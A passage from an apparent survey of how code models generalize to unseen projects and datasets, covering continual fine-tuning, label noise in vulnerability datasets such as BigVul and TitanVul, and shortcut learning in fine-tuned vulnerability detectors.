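The prompted Codex lost more performance than the fine-tuned CodeT5 on both tasks, the reverse of the pattern in clone detection, but it still scored higher than CodeT5 with either set of examples. The small difference between ChatGPT's scores in the two conditions is weak evidence of robustness, because it often refused to answer vague inputs. Each refusal scored zero, which lowered its results in both conditions.

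Local examples may help partly by showing a model how a project words its comments, since matching phrasing raises the BLEU score. They also supply information a model could not guess. In some published outputs, the version of CodeT5 trained on local examples used the project's own member names correctly where the others did not.

A new project may have no labelled examples, so Arakelyan and colleagues compared three ways to do without them. Multitask learning trains one model on many projects. Meta-learning aims to find starting weights that can be adapted to a new project with a few further updates. Retrieval searches the existing training data for the functions most similar to those in the new project and uses them as examples.

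Neither multitask learning nor meta-learning closed the gap alone. Both produce a general starting point with nothing specific to the new project. Retrieval chooses examples to suit the code at hand and needs only unlabelled functions from the project. With four examples retrieved for each function, Codex scored about 20.6 BLEU on summaries for new projects, slightly more than with eight examples from the project itself. Its score fell to 12.7 when the four examples were sampled from those retrieved for the project as a whole.

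CodeT5 performed best after multitask training followed by fine-tuning on retrieved examples. On code generation, this could beat fine-tuning on 32 examples from the new project. Retrieving 32 examples per test function almost always gave worse results than retrieving four or eight.

Part of this success came from copying. Arakelyan and colleagues found that some retrieved examples were near duplicates of test functions, so the model could almost reproduce the reference answer. Retrieval also helped less when the test functions came from a different dataset, even though both datasets came from GitHub. A company whose private code has few close matches in public projects would probably see a smaller gain.

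### Continual fine-tuning and forgetting

Another option is to keep fine-tuning a model as the software changes. Weyssow and colleagues simulated this with their two small Java models. They left code that used selected programming interfaces (APIs) out of pretraining, then introduced it in five fine-tuning stages: general utilities, security, Android, web development and Google's Guava library. The task was to predict the next API call in a method.

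Even after pretraining on more than nine million Java methods, the GPT-2-style model was much less accurate on libraries it had not seen. Before fine-tuning, it predicted 72.9% of calls correctly on familiar APIs, 40.8% on new ones, and 23.8% on Android code.

Fine-tuning on each new group of APIs improved performance on that group but reduced it on earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The model with the same architecture as CodeBERT predicted 58.4% of security calls correctly just after training on them, but only 32.9% after the next stage, on Android code. The GPT-2-style model fell from 60.9% to 57.7% over the same stages. Weyssow and colleagues think the CodeBERT-style model was less stable because its output layer started from random weights.

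Retraining on all earlier examples at every stage nearly eliminated forgetting, but a team using this method must store all those examples and do more training at each stage. The models also did worse on the newest APIs. On Guava, the GPT-2-style model averaged 42.8% with this method and 50.5% with ordinary sequential fine-tuning.

Replay, a less demanding remedy, mixes a small sample of old examples into each new training stage. Storing only 200 examples cut the CodeBERT-style model's total loss on security calls from 23.4 to 10.6 points and slightly raised its score on Guava. Other methods penalise changes to weights that were important for earlier data, so they need no stored examples. One of them reduced the loss on security calls to 8.1 points, but the model scored about 3 points lower on Guava.

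A team also needs to know when to update its model. Shi and colleagues tested nine automatic detectors of unfamiliar code on classification tasks. On the Python dataset where syntax changes reduced accuracy the most, every detector scored below 59 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. A model can therefore become much less accurate without triggering a useful warning.

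### Unseen projects in 2025 and 2026

The most direct recent comparison uses compiled programs. Compilation turns source code into machine instructions, and developers often strip out the function names before release. A decompiler can rebuild approximate C code, but with placeholders such as `sub_0BA6E0` as function names. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Binary Code Understanding*, Shang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested 16 zero-shot language models and three small specialised models on suggesting names for 2,000 functions from 12 projects, including FFmpeg, Redis and OpenSSL. They scored each suggestion by the words it shared with the function's original name.

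The best language model, CodeLlama with 34 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 26.8, while the specialised models scored 11.2, 6.7 and 3.0. Shang and colleagues attribute the specialised models' low scores to overfitting, because two of them were trained largely on GNU programs, which share code and naming habits, and their original test sets also came from GNU programs. The researchers did not retest the specialised models on familiar code, so the size of the drop cannot be calculated from their results.

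The language models may also have had an advantage because the functions' source code, with the real names, is public and popular. A web search did not find decompiled versions of these functions, but a model could have recognised a function from its surviving text strings, and scores did rise with the amount of such text. The study's second task, summarising functions, is a less reliable comparison because ChatGPT, which ranked first, also wrote the reference summaries.

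Fine-tuning on GNU programs sometimes improved results on other projects. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned four language models of 7 to 15 billion parameters on 30,000 GNU functions, which raised F1 on 12 other projects by an average of 6.3 points. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters improved from 22.7 to 29.6. Prompting with two examples produced similar gains for some models and raised GPT-3.5 from 18.1 to 27.4.

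Absolute performance remains low on newer tests. In *REBENCH* (2026), Qwen3 scored between 12 and 17 F1 on 64-bit programs, depending on how the compiler optimised them. In *REFORGE* (2026), language models reproduced the exact name in only 1.9% to 7.1% of cases, though some other answers were near synonyms, such as "matrix multiplication" for "mat multiply".

Language models can also perform poorly on unfamiliar source code. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) reports that leading models without further training scored far lower on a new set of codebases than on public benchmarks. It treats the lower scores as a sign that the models had not trained on the code, but harder questions could also explain them.

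In *Code2LoRA*, Hotsko, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison because every method uses the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters. The model completes a Python test by predicting the expected value, such as the 5 in `assert add(2, 3) == 5`. They fine-tuned it on 409 projects, then evaluated it on held-out tasks from those projects and on tasks from 52 new projects. The table gives the percentage of exact answers.

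| Method | Projects used in training | New projects | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 46.8 | 45.7 | 1.1 |
| No fine-tuning, relevant definitions added to the prompt | 50.0 | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 55.9 | 51.4 | 4.5 |

Fine-tuning led to a larger drop on new projects, as it did in clone detection, but the fine-tuned model still gave the most correct answers. Its lead was larger on 92 projects created after April 2025, which the model could not have seen in pretraining because it was released in 2024. The model answered 44.6% correctly on these projects without fine-tuning, 56.7% with relevant definitions in the prompt, and 72.3% after LoRA fine-tuning on other projects.

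Hotsko and colleagues also developed a new form of continual adaptation, in which a second network reads each code change and generates new LoRA weights for that project. This raised the score on the newest projects to 74.1%. Updating the weights for one project cannot overwrite those for another, which avoids the forgetting that affected the Java models. The experiment covers one language and one fairly small model, so a much larger model with the same definitions in its prompt might need less fine-tuning, or none.

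## Vulnerability detectors moved from one dataset to another

Fine-tuned vulnerability detectors, like fine-tuned clone detectors, can score above 90 F1 on the dataset they were trained on but do no better than chance on another. Much of this failure comes from the training data. When researchers trained UniXcoder on cleaner examples, its accuracy on the same independent test rose from 52% to 77%. None of the experiments below includes a prompted model, so they provide evidence only about fine-tuned models.

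### Four detectors on four datasets

Lu and Lagaisse trained four detectors separately on each of four datasets (Juliet, Devign, BigVul and ICVul) and tested every trained version on all four. LineVul, a fine-tuned CodeBERT, and VulBERTa, a similar network pretrained on C and C++, read code as text. ReVeal and Devign (which shares its name with the dataset) turn each function into a graph of its syntax, control flow and data flow. Lu and Lagaisse removed duplicate functions within each dataset and kept each test set fixed, so they tested every version on the same functions.

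The table gives LineVul's F1 scores. The last row gives the F1 score of a program that flags every function, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each test set.

| LineVul trained on | Juliet | Devign | BigVul | ICVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 94.5 | 54.0 | 10.7 | 51.2 |
| Devign | 53.1 | 60.1 | 9.3 | 55.9 |
| BigVul | 0 | 1.9 | 91 | 13.1 |
| ICVul | 31.3 | 58.3 | 11.8 | 51.7 |
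| Flagging every function | 54 | 63 | 11 | 56 |

After training on BigVul, LineVul found none of the vulnerable functions in Juliet and only 1% of those in Devign. After training on Devign, it flagged 95% of the vulnerable functions in Juliet and 99% of those in ICVul, but also nearly all the safe ones. The Devign-trained version had much higher F1 scores but was no better at distinguishing vulnerable functions from safe ones. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the published accuracy and recall, was between 44% and 55% for all twelve combinations of different training and test sets.

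The F1 scores partly reflect how often a detector labels functions as vulnerable. Only 6% of BigVul's functions are vulnerable, compared with 46% of Devign's, so a model trained on BigVul can do well on that dataset by flagging very few functions.

LineVul also did no better than chance on held-out ICVul functions after training on ICVul. The dataset has fairly strict labels but only 15,396 functions, and Lu and Lagaisse suggest that it may be too small to offer enough variety. The ICVul-trained model's poor results on other datasets hardly show a failure to generalize, since it had learned little from ICVul.

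The other detectors did not transfer reliably either. ReVeal reads code as a graph instead of as text, but its F1 still fell from 23.6 on BigVul to below 1 on the other three datasets. When trained on BigVul, VulBERTa was 94.4% accurate on that dataset but had an F1 of 0.19, because it labeled almost everything safe. Its preprocessing had also discarded part of the training data.

This design cannot show which difference between the datasets reduced performance, as Lu and Lagaisse acknowledge, because projects, labels and base rates all change together. Isolating the effect of labelling, for example, would require training the same model twice on the same functions, with a different labelling rule each time.

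F1 can fall sharply just because vulnerable functions are rarer in the new dataset. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, tested LineVul and three other detectors on whole codebases from ten projects. Their test set had 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, and F1 fell by up to 91 points. If LineVul had kept its BigVul recall of 86% and its false positive rate of about 0.16%, its precision would still have dropped from 97% to 39% and its F1 from 91 to 54. Only a loss beyond those 37 points would show that LineVul had become less accurate.

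Ho Le Viet, Nguyen Kim and Ta Quang (2026) report a milder result in *Evaluating the Out-of-Domain Generalization in Source Code Vulnerability Detection*. They sorted test data from Devign, Juliet, BigVul and the US National Vulnerability Database by how far it differed from the training data. Accuracy and F1 fell by 10% to 25%, with the largest drops on the code that differed most. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT did better than older statistical methods, but no model performed consistently across all the sources.

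### How repairs become labels

Early datasets such as Juliet have reliable labels because their creators wrote each flaw into the code on purpose, but these artificial flaws are easier to detect than real ones. According to *Beyond the Diff* (2026), most later datasets label real code much as BigVul does, counting a function changed by a security fix as vulnerable before the change and safe after it.

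This is cheap because no expert has to read the code. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, credit it with making large training sets possible. It also assumes that every function in a security fix was itself insecure, which is often untrue. The following invented commit changes two functions:

```c
// before the fix
void copy_name(char *dst, const char *src) {
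    strcpy(dst, src);                    // copies any length
}
void show_user(const char *name) {
    char buf[64];
    copy_name(buf, name);
    puts(buf);
}

// after the fix
void copy_name(char *dst, const char *src, size_t size) {
    snprintf(dst, size, "%s", src);      // stops at the limit
}
void show_user(const char *name) {
    char buf[64];
    copy_name(buf, name, sizeof(buf));
    puts(buf);
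}
```

The unsafe copy is in `copy_name`. The commit also has to change `show_user`, which must now pass the buffer size to `copy_name`. BigVul's rule labels the old versions of both functions "vulnerable". But `show_user` contains only an ordinary call to `copy_name`, so a model given `show_user` alone has no evidence that `copy_name` is unsafe.

Manual checks suggest such errors are common. *DiverseVul* (2023), which introduced the dataset of the same name, found that only 25% of the "vulnerable" labels it checked in BigVul were correct, compared with 60% in DiverseVul. It counted a label as wrong if the flaw could not be recognised from that function alone, although earlier auditors had accepted such labels. The 25% is therefore a strict estimate, but the standard suits detectors that read one function at a time.

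*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) sorted 61 wrong labels from BigVul by cause. In 29 cases, the function had changed only to fit a repair made elsewhere, like `show_user` above. Another 19 functions had unrelated changes in the same commit. The remaining 13 came from commits that did not fix the vulnerability. According to *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), many of BigVul's fixing commits were large or mixed several tasks, and most of the dataset's errors came from tracing fixes to commits, particularly for Chromium. The same paper found fewer problems in Devign, whose creators had checked the commits by hand, but manual checking also kept that dataset small.

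The "safe" labels can be wrong too. When a commit repairs one function, some datasets include functions it left unchanged as safe examples. If a later commit repairs a flaw that was in one of those functions all along, the same code enters the dataset again as vulnerable. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 15% of the vulnerable samples in the ReVeal dataset also appeared there labeled safe.

These labeling mistakes are partly systematic, and they affect training and test samples in the same way. If security commits often touch a certain kind of function, a detector can learn the shortcut of flagging that kind of function, which raises its score on the dataset's own test set. Its score falls when it is tested on labels made by another method. Random mistakes, by contrast, would usually lower a model's score on every test set.

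BigVul seems to contain some easy differences of this kind. Lu and Lagaisse ran functions through CodeBERT before any fine-tuning and plotted the resulting vectors in two dimensions. The average positions of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions were 0.166 apart for BigVul and 0.007 apart for Devign. Such plots distort distances, so the comparison is only suggestive. Lu and Lagaisse also suspect that BigVul's labelling exaggerates the contrast between its classes.

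### Duplicates and skewed flaw types

In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of the remaining problems. They merged seven public datasets into 304,726 pairs of "vulnerable" and "fixed" functions and looked for duplicates, ignoring spaces and line breaks. After they removed repeated pairs, pairs whose two functions were identical, and code that appeared with both labels, only 100,745 pairs remained.

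In CVEfixes, 54% of the pairs repeated another pair. In BigVul, the code labeled vulnerable was identical to the code labeled fixed in 94% of the pairs.

Nearly all of the identical pairs behind that 94% figure are probably functions that the fixes left unchanged, which BigVul's creators labelled non-vulnerable. *Data and Context Matter* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2025) lists 177,736 non-vulnerable and 10,900 vulnerable functions in BigVul, and the number of identical pairs, 177,842, is almost the same as the number of non-vulnerable functions. The figure therefore does not mean that 94% of BigVul's vulnerable labels are wrong. The identical pairs would add contradictory labels only if a researcher treated every row as a vulnerable function and its repair. Of BigVul's 188,636 entries, only about 10,000 are real repairs.

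Duplicates inflate scores when a random split puts one copy in the training set and the other in the test set, because the model can then answer from memory. Nong and colleagues found that 49 of 90 vulnerability datasets did not address overlap between training and test data, although it was a concern for all 90.

A test on another dataset may still include code from the training data. Li, Bui and colleagues found that DiverseVul contains 69.8% of the vulnerabilities in PrimeVul, the stricter dataset that Ding and colleagues built. If a detector is trained on DiverseVul and tested on PrimeVul, most of the test vulnerabilities would also be in its training data unless researchers removed them first.

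The datasets also concentrate on different flaws. Memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, dominate BigVul and PrimeVul. CleanVul and SafeCoder lean towards web flaws, such as letting an attacker insert commands into a database query. In all the datasets, the five to ten most common types in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the catalogue security researchers use to classify flaws, typically make up 55% to 80% of the samples.

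Some dangerous types of vulnerability hardly appear in the merged collection. It has only 21 examples of passwords or keys written directly into the code, but 166 times as many of improper input validation, its most common dangerous weakness. A detector can therefore fail on another dataset because it was trained on few examples of that dataset's flaws, even if every label is correct.

### Training on cleaner data

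Li, Bui and colleagues built a new test set and a new training set to measure how much these faults matter. The test set, BenchVul, covers the 25 weaknesses that the research organisation MITRE ranks as most dangerous. For each weakness, it has 50 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. The first author reviewed every pair to check that it showed a real flaw of the stated type and that the flaw could be understood from one function alone. Seven other researchers then examined 275 of the pairs and judged 253 (92%) correct.

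The training set, TitanVul, has 38,863 vulnerable functions with their repairs, drawn from the same seven public datasets. That was too many to check by hand, so Li, Bui and colleagues used a large language model in three roles. As an "auditor", the model used the code change, the developer's message and the listed weakness to judge whether the change fixed a security flaw. As a "critic", it looked for errors in that judgement. In the third role, it considered both opinions and scored the change from 0 to 3. The researchers then removed any functions that also appeared in BenchVul.

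Six models were fine-tuned on each dataset. The table shows UniXcoder's accuracy. Half the samples are vulnerable, so guessing would score 50%. The second column gives earlier estimates of how many pairs in each dataset are valid repairs.

| Training data | Valid repairs | Own test data | BenchVul | BenchVul, C and C++ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 77.6% | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36% | 59.5% | 52.3% | 51.7% |
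| CVEfixes | 52% | 71.3% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 58.8% | 61.9% | 69.7% |
| PrimeVul | 86% | 54.9% | 64% | 70.6% |
| CleanVul | 91% | 66.5% | 69.5% | 67.4% |
| TitanVul | – | 58.4% | 76.7% | 73.0% |

The model trained on BigVul was the best on its own test data and the worst on BenchVul, where it flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions but only 51% of its warnings were correct. LineVul, also trained on BigVul, flagged almost nothing on Lu and Lagaisse's other datasets. Neither model could tell vulnerable code from safe code outside BigVul. They probably erred in different directions because Li, Bui and colleagues trained theirs on balanced data.

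A model trained on TitanVul showed the opposite pattern, scoring 58.4% on TitanVul's own test data and 76.7% on BenchVul. Li, Bui and colleagues argue that a model can learn general patterns from clean data without fitting the whole dataset well. But a model would normally do better on unfamiliar data only if that data were also easier. TitanVul's held-out functions are paired with nearly identical repaired versions, and some of their labels are probably still wrong. BenchVul has similar pairs, but people selected them because the flaw was visible within the function. UniXcoder trained on DiverseVul or PrimeVul also scored higher on BenchVul than on test data from the dataset it was trained on.

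Comparing results within the BenchVul column avoids this problem, because the test is the same in every row. UniXcoder gained 24.8 points when its training data changed from BigVul to TitanVul. Its architecture and number of parameters did not change, so neither can explain the earlier failure by itself.

Larger models did not benefit from training on BigVul either. After training on it, DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) scored 51.6% on BenchVul and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) scored 51.4%. When trained on TitanVul instead, DeepSeek-Coder scored 78.8%, slightly higher than UniXcoder. Much of the failure of small detectors therefore seems to come from their training data, although a larger model may make better use of good data.

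More data did not make up for lower quality. Li, Bui and colleagues also trained UniXcoder on all seven public datasets combined, with duplicates removed, and it reached only 64.7% on BenchVul. TitanVul is a filtered selection from the same sources, so comparing it with the combined set gives stronger evidence for filtering than comparing it with BigVul, which differs from TitanVul in size and programming languages as well as label quality.

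### Limits of the BenchVul result

Some of UniXcoder's gain may come from similarities between BenchVul and TitanVul, which draw on the same seven datasets. Removing shared functions prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but functions from the same projects, or even the same commits, can remain in both. BenchVul therefore does not test how a model trained on TitanVul performs on new projects.

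Language models also filtered both datasets. For BenchVul they removed changes unrelated to security before people reviewed the rest, and for TitanVul they made the final selection. If the models kept flaws with an obvious textual sign more often than others, both datasets would contain more of those flaws than ordinary software does. A detector could then do well on BenchVul and still miss subtler flaws.

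BenchVul is also partly synthetic. Where the public datasets had too few examples of a weakness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote vulnerable functions and their repairs, and GPT-4o checked them before the human review. The merged collection has only 21 examples of hard-coded passwords and keys, so at least 29 of the 50 pairs for that weakness must be synthetic.

In a further experiment, Li, Bui and colleagues used the same method to write 100 extra vulnerable samples per weakness and added them to TitanVul. UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul rose from 76.7% to 87.4%, and from 60% to 83% on hard-coded passwords and keys. More examples of rare flaws probably helped, but the model may also have learned how language models write vulnerable code. Separate scores for the real and synthetic parts of BenchVul would show how much each effect contributed to the gain.

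Programming language also accounts for some of TitanVul's advantage. BigVul and PrimeVul consist mostly of C and C++, while BenchVul covers several languages. On the 230 BenchVul pairs in C or C++, TitanVul's lead over BigVul shrinks from 24.8 to 17.8 points, and its lead over PrimeVul from about 13 points to 2.4. Those pairs contain 460 functions, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of about 4 points, so TitanVul's lead over PrimeVul could be due to chance. BigVul remains far behind both. Careful labelling helps on C and C++, but there is little evidence that TitanVul's method works better than PrimeVul's stricter rules.

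Not every small model benefited from training on TitanVul. After that training, CodeBERT scored 50.4% on BenchVul and found only 2.4% of the vulnerable functions. It scored higher, 53.0%, after training on BigVul. Its accuracy on TitanVul's own test data was 51.3%, so it had apparently failed to learn the task. GraphCodeBERT reached 56.0%. Both models are similar in size to UniXcoder, so the outcome also depends on pretraining, training settings, or both.

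### Other tests of cleaner training data

Safdar and colleagues report even better results with another cleaned dataset, VulGate, which combines ten earlier datasets with newly collected vulnerabilities up to May 2025. It has 236,663 C and C++ functions, about half of them vulnerable, from 792 projects. They removed duplicates and mislabelled samples, and deliberately included many "hard negatives", safe functions that closely resemble vulnerable ones. A typical example is a vulnerable function after a one-line repair.

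Fine-tuned CodeBERT scored 85.9 F1 on held-out VulGate functions. Fine-tuned UniXcoder-Base-Nine, a version of UniXcoder with extra pretraining on C, C++ and C#, scored 88.9. The table gives both models' scores on three other test sets.

| Test set | Vulnerable / other functions | CodeBERT F1 | UniXcoder-Base-Nine F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2024–2025 | 78 / 1,805 | 75.3 | 76.4 |
| PrimeVul | 7,422 / 7,164 | 87.0 | 89.1 |
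| Written by Claude | 150 / 150 | 17.3 | 64.8 |

Safdar and colleagues call these results a breakthrough in generalization, but the test sets differ in how unfamiliar they are to the models. PrimeVul is one of VulGate's sources. They say they removed all overlap, yet their overview lists only 6,968 vulnerable functions in PrimeVul, fewer than the test contains. The Linux functions date from a period that VulGate also covers, and VulGate's older datasets include Linux code. Both tests probably contain projects that were also in the models' training data.

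The Linux result is still impressive because only 4% of the functions were vulnerable, and CodeBERT found 64 of the 78 vulnerable functions with about 28 false alarms. The functions written by Claude are the clearest case of code from a new source. CodeBERT's precision and recall on them imply an accuracy of about 51%, which is chance level, while UniXcoder-Base-Nine reached about 73%.

UniXcoder-Base-Nine also accepts 1,024 tokens, twice as many as CodeBERT, so truncation removes the flawed part of fewer functions. On BigVul, the longer limit raised the standard UniXcoder's F1 from 84.7 to 94.2. The advantage on unfamiliar code could therefore come from the input length, the extra pretraining or both.

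Safdar and colleagues conclude that encoders, which read the whole input in both directions, suit this task better than decoders, which predict one token after another. CodeBERT and the UniXcoder versions ran as encoders here. But they tested the decoders, CodeGPT-2 and Code Llama, only on BigVul, so the experiment does not show which type works better on unseen projects. They also never tested the same model on the three new sets after training it on BigVul, which would have shown how much VulGate contributed.

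*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) reports a newer experiment with less encouraging results. The researchers combined the PrimeVul, TitanVul and VulGate datasets and kept only memory and resource errors in C and C++, which left 8,065 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. They cut long functions down to the changed lines and up to eight lines around them, so the models did not have to search a long text for the flaw.

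They also separated kinds of shift that Lu and Lagaisse's datasets had mixed. One test group contained projects absent from training, another contained vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, and a third contained known weaknesses repaired in a new way. CodeBERT's accuracy was 61.4% over the whole test set, 57.4% on the 2024 vulnerabilities and 51.7% on the new projects. The new-project group had about 150 pairs, too few to distinguish 51.7% from guessing or to be sure that new projects are harder than later vulnerabilities.

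CodeBERT's pair accuracy was 39.5% on the familiar pairs but only 18.9% on pairs from new projects, below the 25% expected from coin tosses. Models often give two nearly identical functions the same answer, which is right for one and wrong for the other, so the low score does not mean that CodeBERT had learned the opposite of the truth.

Contrastive training, which had corrected CodeBERT's poor performance in one test of clone detection, raised overall accuracy by less than one point here. A larger model did not help much either, with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder reaching 62.7%. Cleaner labels remove one cause of failure, but the models still have to recognise a small fix in unfamiliar code.

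Ievtushenko and colleagues found that they could flag some unreliable answers by measuring how far each test function's vector lay from its nearest neighbour in the training data. CodeBERT's accuracy was 83.4% on the closest tenth of the functions and 47.9% on the most distant tenth. Distance predicted individual errors only modestly well, but a team could use it to send the most distant functions to a human reviewer.

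Training data that resemble the target software may help as much as clean labels. In *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware*, Rumman and Islam (2026) built a human-verified test set for firmware, the built-in software of connected devices. They scored detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Their best detector reached 0.73, compared with 0.44 for the best single-dataset detector, which was trained on PrimeVul. They attribute the gain to firmware-specific training data and the order in which the model received its examples, rather than to model size alone.

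## What fine-tuning teaches a model about vulnerable code

Fine-tuned detectors often learn to recognise the kind of function that tends to be vulnerable and overlook the flaw itself. The clearest evidence is an experiment in which a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters wrongly flagged 94% of functions that developers had already repaired, but only 23% of unrelated safe functions. That model is dozens of times larger than CodeBERT, so having too few parameters is unlikely to be the main cause. The labelled examples and the training objective explain more of the failure.

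### How a shortcut forms

Fine-tuning gives a network code samples and their labels, but not the reasons for the labels. The network can therefore reduce its error by using any feature that separates the two classes, even one unrelated to security.

Suppose a training set contains 100 vulnerable and 100 benign C functions, and 90 of the vulnerable ones and 20 of the benign ones call `memcpy`, which copies a block of memory. The call is dangerous only if the code fails to check that the data fit, but programmers have more chances to make that mistake in functions that copy memory.

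At first, the network gives each label a probability of about 50%. The usual loss for one function is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label, so the average loss starts at about 0.69. The network can reduce it by using the `memcpy` call alone. Of the 110 functions with the call, 90 are vulnerable, so the loss for that group is lowest when the network gives each function an 82% probability of being vulnerable. For the 90 functions without the call, the best probability is 11%. These two probabilities reduce the average loss to 0.42, although the network has learned nothing about length checks.

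Flagging every function that calls `memcpy` gives these results:

| Test set | Vulnerable functions flagged | Other functions flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated benign functions | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 85% |
| Patched versions | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 50% |

The second row assumes that each patch adds a length check and keeps the call. The rule then flags 90% of the patches, and its pair accuracy is zero because it always gives both members of a pair the same answer.

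The rule gets 15% of the training functions wrong, so the network can still reduce its error by learning the real cause of the vulnerability. But that is harder to learn, since it requires tracing where a length comes from and checking whether anything limits it. The network can also reduce its error by memorising the exceptions or learning more shortcuts.

CVE-2015-0243, a flaw in the PostgreSQL database system, has the same structure as the toy example. One affected function filled a buffer in several steps but did not subtract the size of each piece from the amount still to be read, so it could write past the end of the buffer. The fix adds the missing subtraction and leaves the loop and its `memcpy` call in place. A detector that reacts to buffer-copying code will flag both the vulnerable and the fixed version.

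Shortcuts can also be general properties of the code. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier using only classic code metrics, such as simple measures of size and complexity. It found vulnerabilities about as well as the leading language models they tested. When they changed the value of a metric, the language models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount, which suggests that the models were using the metric or something closely tied to it. The similar scores are weaker evidence of this, because two detectors could reach them for different reasons.

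### Unrelated code and patches as training data

TrapEval, a test framework from 2026, measures how much a fine-tuned model depends on the safe examples in its training data. It combines C and C++ functions from DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEfixes into two datasets, each with the same 24,747 vulnerable functions and 19,418 safe ones. The safe functions are unrelated to the vulnerable ones in the first dataset and are patched versions of them in the second. TrapEval splits each dataset into 90% for training and 10% for testing, keeping code from the same commit together.

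They used LoRA to fine-tune five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset, then tested each version on both. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B in percent. The false positive rate is the share of safe functions that the model flags, and balanced accuracy is calculated from this rate and recall. The untuned model was told to reason before answering, while the fine-tuned versions in the table gave only a label.

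| Safe examples in training | Safe examples in the test | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | Unrelated code | 27.2 | 20.0 | 53.6 | 37.9 |
| None (zero-shot) | Patches | 28.2 | 24.8 | 51.7 | 38.4 |
| Unrelated code | Unrelated code | 84.4 | 22.8 | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| Unrelated code | Patches | 97.5 | 94.4 | 51.5 | 72.7 |
| Patches | Unrelated code | 77.1 | 74.9 | 51.1 | 65.9 |
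| Patches | Patches | 72.4 | 62.5 | 55.0 | 66.1 |

After training with unrelated code, Qwen3-8B was good at separating vulnerable functions from other unrelated code but performed close to chance on patches. The other four models behaved almost identically. Their false positive rates were between 22% and 30% on unrelated code and between 94% and 95% on patches.

F1 hides much of this failure. About 56% of the functions in the patch dataset are vulnerable, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have an accuracy of 56% and an F1 of 72. Qwen3-8B's scores were almost the same, at 58.1% and 72.7. Training it on patches made it slightly better at telling the two classes apart but lowered its F1 to 66.1, so a researcher who looked only at F1 would choose the worse detector.

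The untuned, zero-shot model's balanced accuracy fell by only 2 points when patches replaced unrelated code, compared with 29 points for the version trained on unrelated code. The smaller drop may be misleading, because the untuned model was close to chance on both tests and had very little accuracy to lose.

Part of the jump to 94% may come from the model memorizing functions it was trained on. Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, so a model should find the same share of them in each test if the test sets match. Qwen3-8B found 84% in one and 97% in the other. The researchers apparently split the datasets separately, in which case many vulnerable functions from the patch test would also have been in the other dataset's training portion. The model could then have flagged a patch because it closely resembled a vulnerable function from training. It would still have missed the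 repair, but the test would overstate how often a detector makes this mistake on software it has never seen.

Training on patches should have removed the reward for simple shortcuts, since a `memcpy` call cannot distinguish two functions that both contain it. But it did little to replace those shortcuts with anything better. Balanced accuracy was only 55% on new patch pairs and 51% on unrelated code.

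Wrong labels make the patch task harder, because no detector can separate a pair whose "vulnerable" member contains no flaw. But they are unlikely to explain the whole result. If 40% of the pairs were mislabelled, a detector that guessed on those and judged the rest correctly would still reach about 80% accuracy.

Accuracy correlated weakly with the size of the repair for all five models. In a further test with complete pairs, TrapEval grouped the pairs by how similar the code was before and after the repair, as measured by CodeBLEU. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 53.8% on the most similar pairs to 64.1% on the least similar ones (guessing would give 50%). This trend alone does not show that the model relied on a shortcut, because smaller repairs are also harder for people to spot.

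### Fine-tuning with explanations

TrapEval also tried to teach the models why code was vulnerable. It gave GPT-5.4 each function with its correct label, the type of weakness and the developer's message, and asked for a step-by-step explanation. It then fine-tuned the same five models to give an explanation before the verdict.

This reduced false alarms on patches. For Llama 3.1 8B trained with unrelated code, the false positive rate fell from 94.4% to 64.6%. Recall also fell, from 97.0% to 69.4%, so the model flagged fewer vulnerable functions as well as fewer patched ones. It was hardly better at telling them apart, with balanced accuracy rising only from 51.3% to 52.4%. On unrelated code, its balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 69%.

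Another language model sorted the mistaken explanations into eight categories. It attributed many false alarms to misread control flow or mistakes about what a library function does. In one test of Qwen2.5-Coder on patches, these two categories accounted for half the false alarms. Missed flaws more often involved the wrong type of vulnerability or mistakes about code that runs in parallel. The categories describe the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how the models reached their verdicts.

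All five models in TrapEval failed on patches much as small models do, so their larger size did not prevent them from learning shortcuts that the training data rewarded. TrapEval includes no small code model and no model above 8 billion parameters, so it cannot show how much size helps when other conditions are equal.

### Edits that preserve behaviour

A patch removes a vulnerability but leaves most of the code's text unchanged. Researchers can also change a program's text without changing what it does, as in the rewriting test of clone detectors. A detector that has learned the cause of a flaw should give the same answer before and after this second kind of edit.

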